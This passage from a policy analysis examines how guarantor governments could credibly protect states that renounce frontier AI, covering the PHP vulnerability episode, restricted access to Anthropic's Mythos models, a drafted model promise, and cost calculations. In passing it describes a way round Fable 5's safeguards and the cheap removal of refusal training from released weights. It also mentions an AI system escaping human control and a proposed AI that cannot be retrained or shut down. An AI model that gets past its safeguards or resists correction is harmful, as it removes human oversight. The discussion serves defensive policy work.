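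- **A penalty for breaking the promise.** This works better in principle, because only a government that breaks its word has to pay. The penalty would have to exceed everything the government could gain by dominating others, and a damaged reputation might not matter much to a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation.
- **A change of government.** Even a sincere promise may not last, because new officials can take over and existing ones may become more ambitious as their power grows.

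The United States could go further and build AI systems that were unable or unwilling to help it attack other countries. Foreign governments would then have to check the systems they knew about and make sure there were no secret ones, which might mean tracking much of the computing power inside the United States. Even an AI system that refused to plan an attack could contribute to research that later produced a weapon.

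These difficulties are greatest if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. Patell and Guest think real governments will be less sure. They may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would abuse it, so modest reassurance could be enough to prevent a war. The reassurance might also be needed only until other states caught up. This last point does not help a state that has agreed to restrain itself, because it has agreed not to catch up. Such a state would be much better off if the superpowers also stopped.

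Many countries already depend on a guarantor that could defeat them. Japan could not defend itself against the United States, but its government does not expect to have to. That trust rests on decades of shared interests, which a new promise would not create. Ukraine gave up its nuclear weapons after receiving assurances from three nuclear powers, and one of them, Russia, later invaded it. A restraining state could reduce this risk by choosing several guarantors that would watch one another, or smaller ones less able to dominate it, although smaller guarantors would probably have weaker AI to offer.

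### Attacks that start before anyone consults

After the attacks of September 2001, NATO took a day to invoke Article 5 provisionally. Its cyber response team is supposed to leave within 24 hours. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, showed that responding after a day could be too late.

Researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024 but did not think anyone could exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working attacks, according to *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026). An attacker could use the bugs to run commands on a web server without a password. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the foundation spent months secretly getting fixes to the largest web hosts.

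Details leaked before the planned announcement (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*), and the foundation published the fixes on 21 October. Amazon traced the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fixes (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Cloudflare, which filters web traffic, soon counted millions of attempts. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks went offline, although German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no attempt that had succeeded.

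By 26 October there were no reports of the mass break-ins that many experts had feared, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One research group's decoy servers had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries. The confirmed successes were against decoys that another researcher had deliberately made easy to attack.

A few real victims emerged three days later, when the security company Dream reported that intruders had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). The intruders had looked for targets only in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and concentrated on servers linked to the US government. Dream blamed a Chinese attacker because of the language, tools and AI models involved. This evidence is suggestive but weak, since anyone can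 use Chinese software, and the intruders had also installed Claude Code, an American product.

In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been justified. Whittaker credits the secret distribution of repairs, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Luck may not help next time. The security company Trail of Bits says it has developed a reliable way to exploit the same flaws, but has not published it.

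No alliance could have consulted its members in time to respond usefully, because the first attempts came before most governments knew the flaws existed. A faster decision might also have been wrong. On 23 October the security company Palo Alto Networks linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws, but withdrew the claim two days later. A guarantor acting on the first report might have sent specialists to look for the wrong problem.

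The PHP case counts against a promise that takes effect only after an attack, but it suggests that help before an attack is more valuable. The big web hosts were safer because they received the fixes early. A guarantor could arrange for a restraining state's response team to get the same early warning, without anyone first having to decide whether an armed attack had occurred.

### Defences that companies own

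A government that promises troops can order its own army to go, but the best AI tools for defending networks belong to companies. Those companies choose their customers, and their home governments can overrule those choices.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public (Willison, 2026). The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, all based in the United States. Most are large technology companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google, but they also include a bank, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations got access, and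 Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use of the model.

The US government also had access. Britain's AI Security Institute received and tested the model, and the EU said Anthropic had offered it access after talks. On 2 June Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including some in power, water and healthcare. Chatham House therefore slightly overstated the limits when it said on 3 June that the rest of the world was excluded, but no country had a right to be included.

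Small countries are also unlikely to come first when a company decides whom to help. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Costa Rica has about five million people, so an attack on its health service would affect far fewer. Such a country would benefit mainly indirectly, from repairs to widely used software.

In June the American government showed that it could cut off even vetted customers. Anthropic had just launched two models, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations. On 12 June the government ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check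 users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, while its other models remained available.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had returned a few days earlier for about 100 American organisations that run critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that Anthropic still had to arrange access for foreign partners with the government.

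The order made no exception for citizens of allied countries. Accounts of its motive differ. Fortune (2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the administration was punishing Anthropic, with which it had been feuding over military uses of AI. If so, foreign users lost access because of a domestic dispute.

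OpenAI was also affected. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to RANE (2026). In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but did not publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Foreign governments therefore cannot read the rules that might determine whether their defenders keep access to their AI tools.

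A supplier can also make a service worse without withdrawing it. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, warns of a "soft kill switch", where the supplier slows responses, reduces accuracy or provides an older version of the model. The customer might not notice, and the supplier could deny it. Gupta wants contracts that forbid suppliers from withdrawing a service during a conflict and require them to disclose important changes. Such contracts would restrain a company, but Anthropic could not have used one to defy the June order.

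A guarantor government would have to give up some of its freedom to issue such orders. The June episode at least shows that Washington has the power to make this kind of promise. It could agree in advance not to apply export controls to a restraining state's hospitals and power companies, or to give notice before cutting them off. The EU's reserve of private response firms is a partial precedent, but those firms supply engineers, who are much easier to replace than a model that only one company has.

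### Help that is also a weapon

An AI model that finds software flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, whereas an anti-aircraft missile is of little use for invading a neighbour. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at security to its general ability to understand and change complex software. A developer cannot easily remove the offensive uses of that ability while keeping the defensive ones.

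The June order illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. A defender would make the same request. Anthropic said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and that other public models could find them too.

A guarantor that supplied an unrestricted model might give a restraining state the capability that state had agreed to forgo. The state's neighbours and other members of the agreement would have reason to object. Adding safeguards to the model first would not solve this if the state received its own copy. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

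The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with a similar problem. It allows states without nuclear weapons to use nuclear energy, and inspectors check that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But a country with reactor fuel still has to do a lot of work to build a bomb, which gives inspectors time to notice. Someone with Mythos could switch from defence to attack by typing a different request.

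A state that has promised only not to develop frontier AI can still use a foreign model for defence without breaking its promise. The guarantor could also keep the model, run it on the state's behalf and hand over the repairs. Access already works roughly this way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that only vetted organisations can use. The public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days by default to watch for misuse.

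Under such an arrangement, a foreign company could hold a record of the weaknesses in a country's power grid for a month. Anthropic plans to let customers store the monitored data on their own systems, which would help, but the state would still have to trust its supplier a great deal.

Some of the most useful help does not require handing over a model. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Engineers can repair old hospital software without giving the hospital a tool it could use to attack others. They should start soon after the search for flaws, because a list of unrepaired flaws is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner.

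### Harm that does not come through a network

The cyber promises concern attacks on computers, but advanced AI could also help a hostile government design a disease, manipulate an election or put pressure on another country's economy. Patell and Guest include skilfully designed influence operations and new "wonder weapons" among the possible uses of powerful AI, although they consider these capabilities speculative. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5.2 partly because of the biological risk.

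A foreign state's deliberate release of a deadly disease would fit existing promises reasonably well, since an epidemic that killed thousands could meet the test of scale and effects. But the outbreak might look natural for weeks, and the victim would need vaccines and doctors rather than malware analysts. The EU's Article 222, which covers disasters, would suit such an attack better than a cyber pledge.

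Persuasion is much harder to include in a defence promise. An influence campaign may break no machines and injure nobody, and a government that loses an election has a motive to blame foreigners. Even if the campaign were proven, the guarantor could not repair voters' opinions the way it could a network. It could share evidence about who was behind the messages, but a promise to do more could draw it into its partner's domestic politics.

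Economic pressure is often legal, and it may come from the guarantor itself. Gupta writes that politics influenced which countries got priority shipments of Nvidia's newest AI chips in late 2025. A restraining state would be especially vulnerable to such pressure because it would rely on others for its AI. Mutual defence clauses are not designed to protect a country from its ally's export policy, so the state would need a commitment on supply instead.

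A promise can be useful without covering every kind of harm, as the cyber promises show. But the state would have to know which harms its guarantor had left out before deciding what it could safely give up.

### Which differences defeat the precedent?

The comparison is weakest when a state distrusts its guarantor. NATO's record shows that governments that already trust each other can extend an old promise to a new kind of attack, but it includes no example of a state giving up a source of strength in reliance on a country it fears. The precedent therefore fails for a state with no close ties to Washington or Beijing, unless the superpowers also accept limits on their own AI. Distrust matters less for Japan and South Korea, which have already trusted the United States with their survival.

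Private ownership of the AI tools is a nearly as serious problem, and it affects close allies too. Foreign governments helped Albania and Costa Rica because they had specialists and were willing to send them. A government that promised AI defence might be just as willing but have nothing to send without a company's consent, or the company might be willing but its government might forbid it. Governments could solve this by agreement, but the American government would have to restrict its own power over exports, which no cyber defence promise has required it to do.

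Because the same AI capabilities can serve both defence and attack, a promise to defend a state cannot include giving it an unrestricted model, but it can still include early warnings, repairs and supervised access.

The other differences mainly affect how an AI assurance should be drafted. Its description of what the state gives up and receives in return should borrow more from the nuclear umbrella than from the Cyber Defence Pledge. Because attacks can begin within hours of a flaw becoming public, or even earlier, most of the help should be in place beforehand. The text should also name the harms it covers, so that a state does not give up frontier AI in the belief that a promise about cyberattacks will protect it from an epidemic.

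## How could an AI assurance be worded, triggered and made credible?

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have renounced chemical weapons and have a right to receive help if someone uses them against a member. Unlike NATO's Article 5, the convention specifies what help members should get and how soon. The details are in Article X, which the OPCW, the organisation that administers the convention, publishes as *Assistance and Protection Against Chemical Weapons*.

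The article defines assistance as protection, such as detectors, antidotes, decontamination and expert advice. It does not cover retaliation. Every member must pay into a voluntary fund, agree with the OPCW to supply help on demand, or declare what kind of help it might send. A member that believes someone has attacked or threatened it with chemical weapons applies to the OPCW's Director-General, and the following timetable begins:

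1. The Director-General passes the request on immediately. States that have volunteered emergency help should send it within 12 hours.
2. An investigation starts within 24 hours and should take no more than 72, though the Director-General can extend it.
3. The Executive Council meets within 24 hours of receiving the report. It then has another 24 hours to decide, by simple majority, whether to send more help.
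4. If there is already enough proof of victims and the need is urgent, the Director-General can release emergency help without waiting for a vote.

A member can still satisfy the article with a small payment into the fund, but a victim knows whom to ask, what it may receive and when to expect an answer.

### A model promise

Guarantors could adapt this timetable to AI-enabled attacks. The text below is invented, and its numbers are only examples.

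1. A restraining state qualifies for help unless the AI agreement's inspectors have found that it broke its commitment.
2. The guarantors will send technical help, at the state's request, if a hostile cyber operation disrupts a listed essential service for at least 50,000 people or is about to do so. The state need not show who is responsible or that the attacker used AI.
3. A duty officer will answer within one hour. At least 15 analysts will start work remotely within four hours, and a team of at least 40 will arrive within 24. They will use the best defensive AI available to the guarantors' own governments.
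4. If an independent panel finds another state responsible, the guarantors will impose sanctions on it within 30 days, unless a majority of them votes against.
5. If the operation amounts to an armed attack and the state asks for collective defence, each guarantor will assist it by such action as that guarantor considers necessary, including armed force.
6. No guarantor will use AI to attack or threaten the state. None will cut off its defensive AI during an attack, or at any other time without 90 days' notice.
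7. If the technical help has not arrived within 72 hours, the state may leave the AI agreement on four months' notice.

Clause 1 is there because a guarantor that wanted to avoid helping could accuse the victim of secretly developing frontier AI, and nobody could check the accusation during an emergency. The text covers only attacks through computer networks, so a state that also feared an engineered disease would need a separate clause.

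### Consulting, repairing or defending

A duty to consult, like the one the United States gave Australia in 2011, is the easiest to accept. But a guarantor can fulfil it by holding a meeting, without giving the attacked state any practical help, such as restoring its electricity.

A duty to defend is weaker than it sounds. Governments hedge it with phrases like "deems necessary", as clause 5 does in effect, and most cyberattacks are too minor to trigger it.

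A duty to send defined technical help is more modest than a duty to defend, but it would apply much more often and a breach would be obvious, for example if 15 promised analysts were not at work by the fourth hour. Sending help is also a far smaller burden than going to war, so a guarantor has less reason to break the promise.

The drafters of an assurance would have to be careful with even small words. Under Article I of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each party "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures by other Parties" to stop outsiders from developing superintelligence. Because of the "or", a party could comply by doing nothing. The same "or" would make an assurance to a restraining state worthless.

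### Why harm is a better trigger than AI

If an AI assurance covered only attacks that used AI, the victim would have to prove that AI was used, and often it could not. There is no test for AI use equivalent to a chemist's test for nerve agent. After the attack on Polish energy sites, investigators could say only that a language model had probably written one of the wipers. An attacker could also use AI to find a flaw and then exploit it by hand. As more hackers use AI for routine work, the condition would also exclude fewer attacks.

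The trigger for Clause 2 is therefore the harm done. A hospital needs its records back whether a person or a machine destroyed them. This trigger would also cover an attack by an AI system that no government controlled. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) warn that threats of punishment may not work on such a system. Repairs would still help its victims.

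Guarantors could fairly object that they would be paying to repair damage caused by ordinary criminals, but the threshold of 50,000 people would exclude most incidents. The attacked state could also bear part of the cost if it had neglected its defences, for instance by leaving a publicly known flaw unrepaired for two years, as Albania did.

A state might exaggerate an attack, or someone might stage one. Finke raises a similar problem with relaxing limits on AI only after a period without incidents, since anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident deliberately. The danger is small for technical help, because a false alarm wastes a few days of analysts' time, but sanctions and force need better evidence.

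### Three steps

The model promise matches the evidence it requires to the seriousness of the response.

| Step | What the state must establish | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical help | A listed service is failing or about to fail | The duty officer, on the state's request | One hour |
| Sanctions | Another state is responsible | A panel on the facts, then the guarantors | 30 days after the finding |
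| Force | An armed attack, and who carried it out | Each guarantor for itself | None |

A French case shows why sanctions need a separate timetable. On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature in supermarket refrigerators across France, and some shops had to throw away all their perishable food (Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges*, 2026). The attack affected about 700 sites and caused some equipment fires (Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, citing CNN).

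France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards on 9 November, four weeks later. It summoned the Iranian ambassador the next day and said it would seek EU sanctions. The foreign minister also hinted at cyber measures that France would not disclose (Irish, 2026, *France summons Iran envoy over supermarket fridge hack, warns of response*). By 16 November the EU was preparing sanctions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (2026, *EU forbereder sanktioner mod Iran efter cyberangreb i Frankrig*).

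This was quick compared with the six months the EU took in the Polish case, but the food had spoiled long before. France also has large intelligence services, and a small restraining state would probably need longer to identify an attacker. The deadline for sanctions should therefore run from the finding of responsibility, and technical help should not wait for that finding. The case also shows the risk of defining essential services too narrowly, since a list limited to power, water and hospitals would have excluded the victims of this attack.

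### Who should decide?

Requiring consensus reassures guarantors that nobody can commit them against their will, and an attacker has more to fear from a unanimous group. But it also lets a single guarantor block help, as a single ally can in the North Atlantic Council. The model promise does not require consensus at any step, and guarantors that wanted to use force could do so without the others.

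Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept a majority vote on supplementary assistance. This works well for decisions to spend a common fund or send antidotes. Sanctions are harder to decide this way, because a government that lost the vote would have to damage its own trade. Clause 4 makes sanctions the default, so reluctant guarantors would need a majority to stop them. The EU could not accept that clause as a single guarantor without changing its rule that sanctions need unanimity.

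An expert panel would be more independent than a group of governments, but governments may not want to be bound by it. Finke considers letting a council of experts decide when limits on AI development can end. If governments weighed the risks differently from the experts, they would see the council as a threat to their sovereignty. Finke discusses asking the experts narrower questions as one remedy. The panel in clause 4 would therefore decide only whether a state was responsible, while the guarantors kept control of the response.

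Generous and colleagues warn, however, that AI could make confident attribution impossible by producing attacks that are hard to trace and by flooding investigators with false evidence. If they are right, the sanctions clause might hardly ever apply, and the state would rely mainly on technical help.

Automatic release is the fastest method and should cover only technical help. The duty officer would check that the request came from the right government and that a listed service was in trouble, but could not refuse for political reasons. Automatic sanctions or military action would be reckless, since an attacker could plant evidence to trigger them against an innocent country.

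### Paying for help before anyone needs it

A guarantor that has already hired specialists is more likely to send them than one that would have to find them during a crisis. The guarantors might need about 200 specialists to fill 55 places round the clock, since some would be on leave or already deployed. At an assumed $400,000 each, they would cost $80 million a year. That is far more than the EU spends on its reserve of private response firms, but the same people could serve many restraining states.

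Generous and colleagues similarly recommend setting up dedicated teams and resources in advance, in their case for an AI system that escapes human control. They acknowledge that governments have been deeply reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise. Restraining states should therefore ask for several years' funding at once, because an annual budget would be easy to cut after a year without an incident.

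Defence procurement is also slow. Even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. A promise that named a particular AI model could be out of date within months, so clause 3 entitles the state to the best defensive AI that the guarantors' own governments can use.

Contracts for that access are the hardest part to make reliable. Forethought suggests several ways in which middle powers could secure frontier AI:

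- They could host data centres for AI companies in return for guaranteed access.
- They could use so much frontier AI that cutting them off would cost the companies a great deal of revenue.
- They could buy large stakes in the companies once the shares are on the market, again in return for guarantees.
- They could demand "kill switches", which would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

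These proposals are for countries like Britain, Japan and South Korea, which have money or control part of the chip supply. Poorer restraining states could adopt AI widely but could not buy much of Anthropic. A data centre on a state's own territory would also not help much if the supplier's government ordered the company to switch off the model. The kill switch is the least suitable idea for a small state, which would probably lose its guarantor and gain a far more dangerous enemy if it destroyed American data centres.

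*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a technical alternative, in which AI chips have a built-in security processor that enforces agreed rules. A guarantor could place a model on the restraining state's chips so that the guarantor could not take it back and the state could not copy it or remove its safeguards. The state could also use the model privately, so no foreign company would hold a record of the state's weaknesses.

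This would solve several problems, including the danger of handing over an unrestricted model. But rival governments would first have to trust the chips, which means agreeing on a design, supervising the factories and testing for tampering. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread relatively quickly, while strong assurance would take longer. Until then, the state would need a treaty commitment from the supplier's government as well as a contract with the company.

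Forethought also proposes that the United States build a negative assurance into superintelligent AI by designing it to refuse to crush other countries. To be certain of this assurance, those countries would have to know that Americans could not retrain the system, replace it or destroy the computers it runs on. Forethought admits that the United States would then have permanently handed military and political power to an AI, which Americans might consider insane. A restraining state should not make its safety depend on the United States agreeing to this.

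### Early warning and exercises

Early warning is the least demanding part of the promise, and some governments have already agreed to work on it. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine states, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with nine companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The text, which appears in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to information sharing and early warning systems and describes rapid alerts as essential for "collective responses to emerging threats".

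The signatories of the Paris Call do not promise to defend anyone. On practical cooperation, they recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Neither the United States nor China signed it. Even so, a restraining state would benefit from being included in the alerts, provided they covered software flaws that companies had found but not yet disclosed, as the early warnings about PHP did.

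Exercises would show whether the rest of the promise worked. The guarantors' analysts should log in to the state's real networks at least once a year, because expired passwords and missing permissions are easy to overlook on paper. The state could also make an unannounced test call to the duty officer every few months and publish how long the answer took. A guarantor that kept failing would lose credibility before an attack, while the state still had time to look for a replacement.

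### Several guarantors

If each guarantor has a 60% chance of keeping its word, the chance that at least one does is 84% with two guarantors and about 94% with three. These figures assume that the guarantors decide independently, but the same fear of a powerful attacker could deter them all, or each could wait for another to act. The promise should therefore name a guarantor each month to answer first, and another to take over if the first has not replied within an hour.

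Rivals could jointly guarantee a state's safety, much as rivals joined the wartime coalitions that MIRI describes. If the United States and China both did so, each would have a reason to expose an attack by the other. But the state would also be inviting two competing intelligence services into its networks. It could reduce this risk by assigning them different networks, or by having a less powerful guarantor work inside its systems while the superpowers supplied warnings and money.

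States would do best to negotiate an assurance before giving anything up, because a state that renounced frontier AI first and asked for protection afterwards would have little left to offer. Forethought argues that middle powers will lose bargaining power as the United States pulls ahead, and Aarne and Petrie think states that are falling behind may prefer to press for strong guarantees early.

### A right to leave

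The right to leave in clause 7 penalises guarantors that want the AI agreement to survive. The four-month notice period comes from Finke. It is shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

Many arms treaties let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. This wording is open to dispute, and many states still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke rates this kind of exit well for preserving sovereignty but badly for verifiability. Clause 7 is easier to check because it depends only on whether the help arrived within 72 hours.

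The exit rule in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would be dangerous to copy. A member that is party to an armed conflict cannot complete its withdrawal until the conflict ends. Under such a rule, a state that had agreed to restraint could be at war, abandoned by its guarantors and still unable to leave the agreement.

The right to leave has other weaknesses. For a state with no frontier AI programme to restart, leaving would mostly hurt the other members. The right could also give a government that wanted the agreement to collapse a reason to attack a member, in the hope that the guarantors would fail to help. The guarantors could reduce both problems by depositing money in advance, perhaps $500 million, which the attacked state would receive if help did not come. This compensation would give it less reason to leave.

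The promise should also outlast the restraint. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, which the parties could extend by two years if they had not agreed on how to relax the limits. When such an agreement ended, a state that had restrained itself would still be far behind and would need protection while it caught up.

### What would the promise be worth?

Consider an invented state with a 10% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $20 billion. Its expected loss is $2 billion a year. Suppose there is a 50% chance that such an attack triggers the promise and a 60% chance that the guarantors then honour it, and that their help averts 40% of the loss. The yearly value of the promise is:

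0.10 × $20 billion × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.40 = $240 million

This is only 12% of the expected loss, though none of the individual figures is especially pessimistic. Making technical help automatic changes the result considerably.

| Version of the promise | Triggered | Honoured | Loss averted | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 60% | 40% | $240 million |
| Automatic trigger | 100% | 60% | 40% | $480 million |
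| Automatic trigger, help paid for in advance | 100% | 90% | 40% | $720 million |
| The same, but the help is less effective | 100% | 90% | 25% | $450 million |

The last row allows that technicians alone might avert less of the loss than a full response with sanctions or force. The automatic promise is still worth nearly twice as much as the original. It would be worth more than the original as long as technicians averted at least 14% of the loss.

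The state must also consider whether restraint makes an attack more likely. Under the original promise, if giving up frontier AI raised the yearly chance of attack from 10% to about 11.4%, the extra losses would cancel the whole benefit. Under the version in the last row, this would happen at about 12.9%. Neither margin is large, so a promise of help cannot compensate for restraint that leaves a state much more exposed to attack.

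These calculations leave out deterrence. If the promise discouraged one attack in ten, that would save another $200 million a year, but the record of the cyber promises gives little reason to expect this. The calculations also use a fixed chance that guarantors help, although that chance would probably be lowest in the largest attacks, when the guarantors might be victims too.

### An invented attack, hour by hour

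Suppose that at two in the morning attackers use AI to exploit an unknown flaw in the software that controls the power grid in a country of five million people. The table compares what might happen under a NATO-style promise and under the model promise.

| Time | The attack | NATO-style promise | Model promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A wiper spreads through the grid's control computers, and 400,000 people lose power | Nobody abroad knows | Nobody abroad knows |
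| Hour 1 | Engineers realise that it is an attack | Officials telephone friendly governments | The duty officer answers and releases the analysts |
| Hour 4 | The attackers' AI rewrites the wiper to get past the first defences | Two allies have offered analysts, and lawyers are discussing access | 15 analysts are at work under terms agreed the year before |
| Hour 6 | A hospital's generators fail, and six patients die | The government asks NATO for its rapid reaction team | The analysts find the flaw and start closing it elsewhere |
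| Hour 10 | The attackers try the same flaw at the water company | They get in, and the water supply fails | They fail, because the company has closed the flaw |
| Hour 24 | The attackers fall silent | The North Atlantic Council approves the team of six, which sets off | The team of 40 has arrived, and half the homes have power again |
| Hour 72 | No further activity | Half the homes have power again | Almost every home has power again |
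| Day 30 | Evidence points to a neighbouring state | The allies condemn it, and some prepare sanctions | The panel names it, and the guarantors have 30 days to impose sanctions |

Neither promise saves the six patients, and neither makes military help certain. The model promise mainly brings repairs forward by a day or two.

The comparison favours the model promise because it assumes that everything in the text works. An actual NATO member might also do better than the table suggests, because a close ally could send analysts within hours without waiting for the Council, much as Spain helped Costa Rica although the two had no alliance.

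The outcome would be worse if the attackers hit the main guarantor's power grid on the same night. The guarantor's duty officer might have three analysts to spare instead of 15, and its government would be under great pressure to keep even those at home. A second guarantor on another continent, using different control software, could take over at hour 2 if it had practised on the victim's network. Otherwise, it would spend the first day learning how the victim's grid worked.
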